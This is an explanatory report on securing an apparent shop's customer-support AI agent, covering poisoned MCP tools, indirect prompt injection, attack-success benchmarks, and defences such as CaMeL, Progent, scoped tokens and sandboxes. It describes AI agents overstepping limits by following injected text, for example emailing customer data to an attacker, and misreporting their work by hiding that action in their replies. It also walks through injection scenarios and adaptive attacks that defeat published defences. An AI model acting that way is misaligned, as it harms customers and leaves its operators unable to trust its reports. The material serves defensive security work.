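
An inventory of installed software becomes useful once somebody has identified a bad version. For example, OSV lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16, and software can check the shop's inventory against such records. An ordinary package inventory doesn't include servers that other companies run, so the shop would have to list those separately, along with the keys each one holds.

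#### Scanning

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checks tool descriptions for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Most of those nine merely mentioned another tool by name, as good descriptions often do. The attacks it missed were in other languages, looked like policy statements, used invisible characters or were not in the description.

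The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common malicious tools are:

```
correct warnings / all warnings = d·m / (d·m + f·(1 − m))
```

In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, the scanner flags 44.4% of malicious tools and 7.2% of harmless ones. If 0.16% of all tools are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' collection of skills, only about 1% of the scanner's warnings are correct. If 20% are malicious, as Cisco found on ClawHub, about 61% of the warnings are correct.

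This illustration is rough because it applies results for tool descriptions to registries of skills, but Liu and colleagues measured something similar. At most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best scanner that only read files were malicious. When they also ran the skills and reviewed the results by hand, 99.6% of the flagged skills were malicious. Running every new tool in a test environment with fake keys takes more work, but it gives the shop far fewer false alarms.

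#### Isolation

A sandbox limits the damage that a tool's code can do. The malicious calculator could not have given an attacker control of the user's machine from a container without network access. Isolation would have done little against postmark-mcp, because an email tool has to send email and the stolen copies left as part of ordinary messages. It also doesn't stop a poisoned description, because the harness passes the description to the model wherever the tool's code runs. Isolation can also have flaws of its own, as it did at Railway.

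#### Official guidance

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first four risks on the list are hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and supply chain weaknesses. OWASP (2025) gives an example incident for each of these except abuse of identity and privileges, and says that attackers can poison components in MCP while the agent is running. Tool poisoning is third on OWASP's separate list for MCP.

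Government bodies have mostly responded to particular threats. The US National Security Agency published security guidance for MCP in 2026, which Shaikh and Montaruli class as a deployment warning. *SKILLLITE* reports that in June 2026 CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

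The shop can also limit how many publishers it has to trust. It needs only one function from its email provider, so a developer could write a small send_email tool that calls the provider directly. The shop would then control the tool's description and decide when its code changes, though it would still depend on the provider and on the host that stores the key.

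## Text in tool results that steers the next call

An attacker who can't get a malicious tool into the shop's system can still write text that one of the shop's legitimate tools will return. An email tool that works correctly may return an email containing an instruction. If the model follows it, the agent's next call serves whoever wrote the email. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. The attacker only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a document or a database record.

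Attackers already do this on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### A note from the courier

Suppose get_order also returns a delivery note that the courier's driver types. An attacker with access to a driver's account writes in the note for order A-1042 that a damage claim is valid only after the shop has emailed the customer's name, address and past orders to a claims office. The attacker gives their own email address as the office's.

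1. The customer asks for a refund for the lamp.
2. The model calls get_order, which correctly returns both items, their prices and the note.
3. The harness adds this result to the conversation as text.
4. The model calls refund_order for €38, as it should.
5. It then calls send_email with the customer's details and the attacker's address.
6. It tells the customer that the refund is on its way and doesn't mention the other email.

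Every call fits its schema, and every tool works as defined. The shop could remove a tool with a hostile description, but it needs get_order.

### Why models follow such text

The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the courier's note as one sequence of tokens. The harness puts markers around tool results, but the markers are tokens too. Developers also train models not to follow instructions inside tool results, which only makes the models less likely to follow them. A program that queries a database can send the command and the values separately, so that a value never becomes a command, but a language model has no such separate input. *PlanGuard* (2026) traces the vulnerability to this mixing of the user's instructions with untrusted text.

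Ignoring every instruction in a tool result would also break ordinary work. For example, the agent has to follow an error message that tells it to use a future date. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason. The agent has to work out which instructions help with the user's task, and a competent attacker will imitate those.

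### What an injection needs to do harm

The damage depends on what else the agent can do.

| What the agent can do besides reading the note | What the note could cause |
|---|---|
| Only answer the customer | A false or misleading answer |
| Read customer records and send emails | The attacker receives private data |
| Issue refunds or cancel orders | Money or goods go to the wrong person |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes injections as especially dangerous when a model can both access private data and take actions for the user. Removing one of these abilities often helps more than adding another warning to the prompt. If the shop's software fills in the recipient of every email from the customer's account, the courier's note can't make the model email the attacker, though it could still cause a wrong refund.

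As with postmark-mcp, a sandbox that permits email doesn't prevent a data leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected instruction can make the agent send the data in a plausible email.

### How often attacks succeed

Much of the research uses *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark places hostile text where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a program checks the outcome, such as whether money has moved. The benchmark also checks whether the agent can achieve the attacker's goal when a user asks for it directly.

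That last check matters because a weak model can look safe. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without added defences, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But Flash Lite completed 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to do what many of the attackers asked. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of the ordinary tasks and resisted every attack.

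#### A competition with live attackers

People who can make repeated attempts find attacks that are missing from a fixed set. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and an attacker who controls the text of a marketing email tries to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply.

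Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents did harm more often than this, because the concealment rule excludes harmful actions they failed to hide. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough to count as a success in about 53% of those.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. However, the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same knowledge could probably succeed more often than the average.

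The models look less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model the shop uses would therefore do best to develop the text against the most resistant model.

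#### Repeated attempts

Anthropic reports results from a newer benchmark that the competition's organiser, Gray Swan, built with government institutes and model developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 selected attacks.

| Model | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 15 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

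```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

For GPT-5.6 Sol this gives 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the measured figure. The attempts are evidently not independent, probably because nearly every attack fails in some scenarios and many succeed in others. An attacker who can write to many agents still benefits from trying again, and placing text on a public web page costs almost nothing.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

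A fixed test set measures how a defence handles attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the text until the attack works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get harmful answers). In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

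Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks text to distinguish trusted from untrusted material, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates this kind of test and applies it to ten defences. Five of them had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o mini. The adapted attacks got through all of these except Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls from outside the model. More generally, *AutoDojo* found that defences built into the system around the model tended to hold up better.

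#### The zero for Claude Opus 5

In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The best-known recent figure is from browser use, where Anthropic reported in July 2026 that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. That result depends on auto mode, which checks incoming text and automatically reviews outgoing calls. The table shows Anthropic's results with extended thinking switched on.

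| Setting | Attempts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |

For coding and computer use, the safeguards consisted only of the check on incoming text.

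Professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) wrote the browser attacks, and a program checked whether each one worked. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but the 129 environments already contain their attacks, and the company doesn't explain whether the red-teamers could revise them after trying them against auto mode. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes out of 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

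A more capable model isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks on its own. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against either model in any scenario, so those results don't show the large difference between the models. An older test of Claude Opus 4.5 gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. That figure can't serve as a baseline for Opus 5 because the test was designed differently.

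### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

Because a model will sometimes follow injected text, other defences limit what can happen when it does. One model plans the agent's tool calls before any untrusted text is read, and a second model, which has no tools, reads that text. Software outside both models can also record where every value came from.

Willison described the split between a planning model and a reading model in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, added the record of where values come from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. For order A-1042, the planning model might write this program:

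```python
order = get_order("A-1042")
price = ask_reader(f"Find the price of the lamp in: {order}", Euros)
refund_order(order_id="A-1042", amount=price, reason="damaged")
send_email(to=CUSTOMER_EMAIL, body=f"We have refunded €{price}.")
```

The system then works as follows.

1. The planning model sees the customer's request and the tool definitions, but no tool results. It writes the whole program in a restricted version of Python.
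2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls get_order. It stores the result, including the courier's note, in the variable "order". The planning model never sees the contents.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to the result. They record its source and who may read it.
4. The reading model gets the order and returns a price. It has no tools, so if it believes the note, it has no way to send an email.
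5. The interpreter tags the price too, since it depends on the order.
6. Before each call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

The courier's note can no longer add an email to the claims office, because the program was complete before anybody read the note.

#### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this protection control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the calls that the plan allows, and only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. If the plan contains a choice, such as refunding small amounts but asking for a photo for large ones, untrusted text can still influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new branch.

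The note can still corrupt a value. If it causes the reading model to return 83, the program refunds €83. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this limit. With a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. In one example, the reading model copies private notes into a reply, and the plan sends it. Adding tags and a monitor that checks them prevents the reply from being sent, whatever the reading model writes.

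The tags need rules for combining. Nikolaou and colleagues use four levels, in which a higher level means less trust:

```
trusted < user < untrusted < output of the reading model
level(result) = highest level among the values it depends on
```

The "trusted" level is for values written into the program, and "user" is for values from the user's request. A strict policy might refuse any refund whose amount comes from the two highest levels. That would stop the €83 refund, but also the correct €38 refund, because the reading model extracted that price from a record containing the courier's note. The shop could avoid this by having get_order return the price in a separate field that the policy treats as trusted and the program uses directly.

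This problem gets worse when a system sends everything through one model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a rule that gives each response the combined labels of all the messages and tool definitions the model received. The rule is safe but may be too strict, since one untrusted email causes every later response to be labeled untrusted. Some newer methods find the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from only those messages.

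#### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL separately in each agent of a team. In their version of AgentDojo, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the fixed attacks could not show any benefit for that model.

CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent delegates professional work to four specialists. The drop averaged 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models.

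Both experiments ran without policies on the values passed to tools, so they measured only the protection of the plan. Adding policies would stop some attacks that change a value, but would probably also block some legitimate calls. A shop that wants to prevent both false emails and false refunds could therefore lose more legitimate work than these figures indicate.

One reason for the loss is that the planning model, like the models in Rai's code mode, must write code for results it hasn't seen. Here too, the researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns.

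Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If a user writes "Do what my accountant's email asks," the right calls depend on the email's contents, so the planning model can't write them in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) acknowledges that letting the planning model read such content would break the isolation. The shop's refunds are a better fit, since most follow the same few steps.

### From one agent to several

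CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack.

1. The database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.
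2. The coordinator had the records summarised, without its planning model seeing them.
3. It then put the summary into a written request to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, while values from tools travel separately as variables that the model can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool result. In the tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. It lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

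Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If the shop's policy refuses the last call of a long plan, the earlier calls have already run. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a map of all the paths it could take and checks rules against that map before any tool runs. A rule for payments looks like this:

```
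AG( send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted) )
```

AG means that the rule must hold at every point on every path. A payment is allowed only if neither its recipient nor its amount comes from untrusted text. Rules can also require a later event, such as an email to the customer after every refund. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the planning model tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still has to check values that become known only while the program runs.

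*PlanGuard* describes a less restrictive approach. An isolated planner makes a reference list of calls, and a separate check compares the agent's actual calls with that list. The paper reports that no attack succeeded on InjecAgent, a fixed benchmark, but adaptive attackers have previously broken defenses that had near-zero attack success rates on such benchmarks.

All of these plan-based designs treat the user's request as trusted. That suits a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, but the shop's agent serves customers, who may have a reason. If a customer asks for a refund on a stranger's order, CaMeL's planning model can write that refund into the plan without any injection, and only a policy that checks who owns the order can block the call.

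## Access control: whose authority a call carries

Access control determines whether the customer who placed order A-1042 can also get a refund on order A-1024, which a stranger placed.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Delegation gives one party some of another's rights, as when the shop lets a clerk issue refunds. An agent makes delegation harder because it acts for two parties at once. The customer decides what to ask for, but the shop owns the money and has the right to pay it out.

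### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a program that served two parties and mixed up their rights. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computing time. It kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

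The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Its authority came partly from the user who ran it and partly from the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which of the two it was using. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to save output in other directories and SYSX contained other sensitive files. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

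Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

An agent with one powerful key is a confused deputy in the same way. When the shop's agent requests the refund for A-1024, the payment system receives the shop's key, which is valid for every order. The request doesn't identify the customer who asked for it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will make such deputies more common. Agents are also easier to confuse than the compiler was. A user could misdirect the compiler only through a file name, but any text that an agent reads, including a courier's note, might misdirect its next call.

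To prevent this, each call should carry only the rights that both parties can justify:

```
rights of the call = what the shop lets the agent do
                     ∩ what this customer may ask for
```

The symbol ∩ means that a right must be in both sets. The shop could enforce this with something close to a capability. When the customer opens the chat, the harness looks up the customer's orders and gives the model labels such as "order 1" and "order 2". The harness keeps the list that connects labels to real orders, and refund_order accepts only the labels. The model can still write "A-1024", but refund_order will reject it, so the call can't reach the stranger's order.

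### Four ways to authorise a refund

Most systems use keys and tokens instead. A token is a credential that a server issues for a limited purpose and usually for a limited time. The shop could give refund_order one of four kinds of access:

- A shop key allows every operation on every order.
- A refund token allows only refunds, but on any order.
- A customer token allows only refunds on orders placed by the customer who has logged in.
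- A customer token with a price rule also refuses any refund above the price of the item that the call names.

| Error | Shop key | Refund token | Customer token | Customer token with price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool: the agent cancels A-1042 | Goes through | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Wrong order: it refunds the stranger's A-1024 | Goes through | Goes through | Stopped | Stopped |
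| Wrong amount: it refunds €83 for the lamp | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Stopped |
| Injected instruction: a courier's note asks for cancellations or refunds | Goes through | Only refunds go through | Only refunds to this customer go through | Only refunds to this customer go through, up to the item's price |

The narrower tokens protect slightly less than the table suggests. A refund token stops a mistaken cancellation only if the agent has no other credential for cancelling orders, and a support agent may well need one. The customer token doesn't protect the same customer's other orders. The price rule doesn't catch a refund that is too small or one for the wrong item. It also applies to each call separately, so three refunds of €38 would each pass unless the payment system keeps a record of earlier refunds. None of the four restricts send_email, so the courier's note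 could still lead the agent to send customer data to an attacker.

All four checks can still allow a refund that the shop doesn't owe. Suppose the lamp arrived intact and the customer dropped it, or the shop has already sent a replacement. The call still names the right customer, order and price, and no token or price limit contains information about how the lamp broke.

Access control does limit how much such an error can cost. If A-1042 is the customer's only order and the payment system refunds each item once, the shop can lose at most €83 in the conversation. With the shop key, a misled agent could refund every order that the payment system still allows to be refunded.

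### Authorisation in MCP

If the payment company runs refund_order on an MCP server, the shop's agent needs a token issued outside the shop. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version, bases this process on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An OAuth token carries scopes, labels for kinds of access such as "refunds:write".

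The process involves the shop's MCP client, the payment company's MCP server, and an authorisation server that issues the tokens:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the scope it requires and the address of a document that identifies its authorisation server.
2. The client reads the document and finds out how to contact the authorisation server.
3. The client opens a browser page where a person logs in and approves the access. The request names the one MCP server that the token is for.
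4. The authorisation server returns a one-time code. The client exchanges it for a token and proves with a secret that it started the process, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

If the agent later needs a tool that the token doesn't cover, the server refuses with a message like this:

```http
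HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:write"
```

The client can then ask for a new token. Under the specification, the request should include the client's earlier scopes as well as the missing one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. But an agent with varied tasks can, over time, collect permissions that its current task doesn't need.

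#### Tokens that work at only one server

An MCP server must reject any token that the authorisation server didn't issue for it. Suppose the shop's agent also uses a parcel-tracking server that turns out to be malicious. The tracking server receives a token with every request, but the payment company's server won't accept that token.

MCP forbids token passthrough for the same reason. If the payment company's server needs to contact a bank, it must not forward the shop's token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token issued by the bank's authorisation server.

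That leaves open how the bank finds out which person the request is for. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from before the July version, says companies improvise this part in every integration, and points to an open request for a standard method. The July rules require the separate token but don't specify how it should identify the user.

A server that connects clients to another company's service can become a confused deputy. If it uses one fixed identity with that company, an attacker with a stolen authorisation code may get a token without the user's consent. The specification therefore requires such a server to ask the user to consent to each client that registers with it automatically.

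According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July version also now requires clients to check that the issuer named in an authorisation response is the one they expected. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one authorisation server tries to get the client to send that server a code issued by a legitimate one.

#### What a scope cannot express

A token with a scope such as "refunds:write" lets the payment company's server check that the shop may issue refunds, but it doesn't identify the customer asking for one. The person who logs in during the set-up is probably a shop employee, and the payment company has no accounts for the shop's customers, so its server can't check that the customer placed the order. The shop has to check that in its own software, where the customer has logged in.

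An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express finer limits. The shop's software could request a token with details like these:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "order_id": "A-1042",
  "max_amount": "38.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The extension isn't on the list of standards that MCP's authorisation rules build on, so both sides would have to support it separately.

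Authorisation in MCP is also optional. Servers that run on the same machine as the client and communicate with it directly should not use OAuth, and take their credentials from the environment instead. The attacker who broke into Railway was after such environment variables. Some servers that do use OAuth skip parts of it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that many developers still don't name the intended server when requesting a token or check that name when the token arrives, though it gives no figures. Without the check, a token meant for the tracking server might work at the payment company.

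### Rules that software checks at each call

Limits that don't fit in a token can go into rules that the harness applies to each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments. A rule for the lamp could look like this:

```
allow refund_order
  when { order_id = "A-1042" and amount ≤ 38 },
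  fallback return "Refund only the lamp, for at most €38."
```

When the model writes a call, the software collects all rules for that tool and tests the ones that forbid calls before the ones that allow them. The first rule whose conditions are met determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule applies, the software blocks the call. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message so that the model can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

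Progent implements its rules in JSON Schema, where a maximum applies only if the field is present. If the model leaves out the amount, the call could pass a rule that sets only a maximum of 38 and refund the whole €83. To prevent this, the rule's author also has to make the amount mandatory.

#### Who writes the rules

A rule that contains the number 38 suits one customer and one lamp, so nobody can write all such rules by hand. Progent has a language model write them from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A separate program compares the set of calls that the old rules allow, A(P), with the set that the new rules allow, A(P′):

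```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)     narrowing: takes effect automatically
otherwise        expansion: needs approval
```

The comparison uses an SMT solver, software that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. Lowering the refund limit from €83 to €38 narrows the rules. If the courier's note leads the model to allow emails to the claims office, that expands them, and the agent can't send such an email until somebody approves the change.

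Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. They added fixed rules that allowed harmless read-only tools.

| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| The model writes the rules once and never changes them | 2.5% |
| The model updates the rules, and software approves every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

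On ASB, a benchmark with ten other kinds of agents, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all of them.

The 1.0% is a good result, but it mostly reflects GPT-4o's judgement in writing rules rather than the guarantee about expansions. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion, to represent a careless user, so an attack failed only if the model left the harmful permission out of the rules. When the software refused every expansion instead, slightly fewer attacks succeeded.

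*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, which people easily get wrong, and that hostile text in a tool result might loosen those rules during an update. The check on expansions addresses the risk from updates if somebody examines the requests, but it can't detect that the original rules were too broad.

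Like CaMeL, Progent assumes an honest user, so if a customer asks for a refund on the stranger's order A-1024, the model may well write a rule that allows it. The shop therefore needs fixed rules that no request can change. Progent checks these first, and they override the rules for the task:

```
forbid refund_order
  when { not (order_id in CUSTOMER_ORDERS) }
```

The shop's software would fill in CUSTOMER_ORDERS from the login at the start of the conversation. It matters that this rule forbids something rather than allowing it, because a fixed rule that allowed all refunds up to €83 would also override a stricter limit of €38 in the rules for the task.

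When a tool's definition changes, the shop should review its rules as well as the tool's description. If the payment company renames refund_order to reverse_payment, the rule above no longer covers refunds. The agent's refunds would then fail, which the shop would notice quickly. But the agent could refund any order if the model writes a new rule that allows reverse_payment without restricting the order. Similarly, a new optional field for refunding postage could let the agent refund more than an old limit on the amount allows.

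### Sandboxes

Rules on arguments work well for refund_order, which has three fields, but less well for a command line. If a rule forbids the usual command for deleting files, the model could still write a short program that deletes them. Progent also has a version that sits between an existing agent and its MCP servers, but this version can't check tools built into the agent.

A sandbox limits which files an agent's processes can open and which network addresses they can contact, however the model words a command. Either the operating system or a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, enforces these limits. An agent that works on the shop's website might be able to change the project folder and contact a test server, but have no access to the rest of the disk or the network. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards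 and Technology (NIST), suggests a tightly controlled container for agents that run on a user's own computer.

Such a sandbox might have prevented the PocketOS deletion by keeping the file with the token out of the agent's reach.

The agent can still delete everything in the project folder and send data to any address on the allowed list. If the payment key is inside the sandbox, the agent can also issue refunds with it. The shop can instead keep the key outside the sandbox and have the harness check the arguments before adding it to a call. The agent's code then never has the key, but it can still request a refund that passes the checks.

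Companies now sell such controls as products. According to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026), Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software that restricts a running agent with optional hardware-based monitoring.

### Separate identities for agents

If the agent uses a clerk's account, the shop's log will show that the clerk refunded the lamp. If a refund is wrong, the shop can't tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent made it, and it can't block the agent without also blocking the clerk. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the person or system that operates the agent. The log could then show that the agent issued the refund and which employee was responsible for it.

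Several existing standards can help. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts, which is useful if an organization starts and stops many agents. DPoP protects against stolen tokens. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it, but DPoP also requires the sender to prove that it has a private key, so a thief who finds only the token in a log file can't use it.

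An identity doesn't restrict what an agent may do, so the agent also needs narrow permissions. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies recommend both for every agent. The agencies warn that a compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit log.

Delegation gets harder when agents hand work to other agents. Each agent should receive only part of the rights of the agent before it. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard that would carry information about the original authorisation along the whole chain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists delegated authority and access control for large numbers of agents among the questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

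If a customer gives a shopping agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. According to NIST, standards bodies are in the early stages of looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user.

### What organisations do in practice

NIST's post describes practices that security staff have warned against for decades:

- People give agents their own passwords.
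- Developers equip agents with keys that don't expire and leave them in configuration files and logs.
- Agents get broad roles instead of permissions for a task.
- Agents run on a user's computer with all of that user's rights.

The PocketOS token fits this description, but NIST doesn't say how common each practice is. The post is based on talks with the industry and public comments on an earlier NIST paper, and people who comment on such papers probably think about security more than most. A representative audit would have to cover the credentials agents hold, including those nobody remembers issuing.

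In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

#### The work at NIST

The earlier paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a February draft that proposes a project on agents in companies and public agencies. NIST plans to build example systems from commercially available products and publish a practical guide. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

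The project will cover how to identify agents, limit their access, link them to the people they act for, record what they do, and track where their data came from. At first it will exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would include the shop's own support agent but not a customer's shopping agent.

In September 2026, NIST published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series on agents, followed in October.

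### Narrow permissions and unfinished tasks

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Unlike a clerk's duties, which change slowly, an agent's needs may change in the middle of a task.

Narrow rules, like CaMeL's fixed plans, work poorly when a user asks an agent to do what an email says. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the initial rules only let the agent search for the email. But the email contains instructions to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, which takes three more tools. The task fails if the rules can't expand, but if they expand whenever a tool result contains instructions that need more tools, an attacker can write such instructions too.

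In their tests, agents completed more tasks when the model could update the rules than when the rules stayed fixed. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would rarely have had to approve one. However, the 6% is a share of updates, not of tasks, and many of the benchmark's requests state clearly what the user wants. An agent with vaguer instructions would probably need approval more often.

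More precise rules can also reduce the conflict. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes every tool the task doesn't seem to need. The agent completed fewer tasks with that defence than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded, because the defence could only block a tool entirely or allow it with any arguments. Progent could allow messages to the user and block messages to everybody else. Across the models tested, Progent reduced the share of completed tasks slightly or not at all. CaMeL reduced it far more in the tests described earlier, though those used a different benchmark.

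For the shop, a narrow limit is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes in extra work. Suppose that one request in 50 needs something outside the agent's permissions, such as a refund for a gift that somebody else ordered, and that passing it to a clerk costs €4. The limit then costs an average of €0.08 per request:

```
€4 / 50 = €0.08 per request
€45 / €0.08 ≈ 560 requests
```

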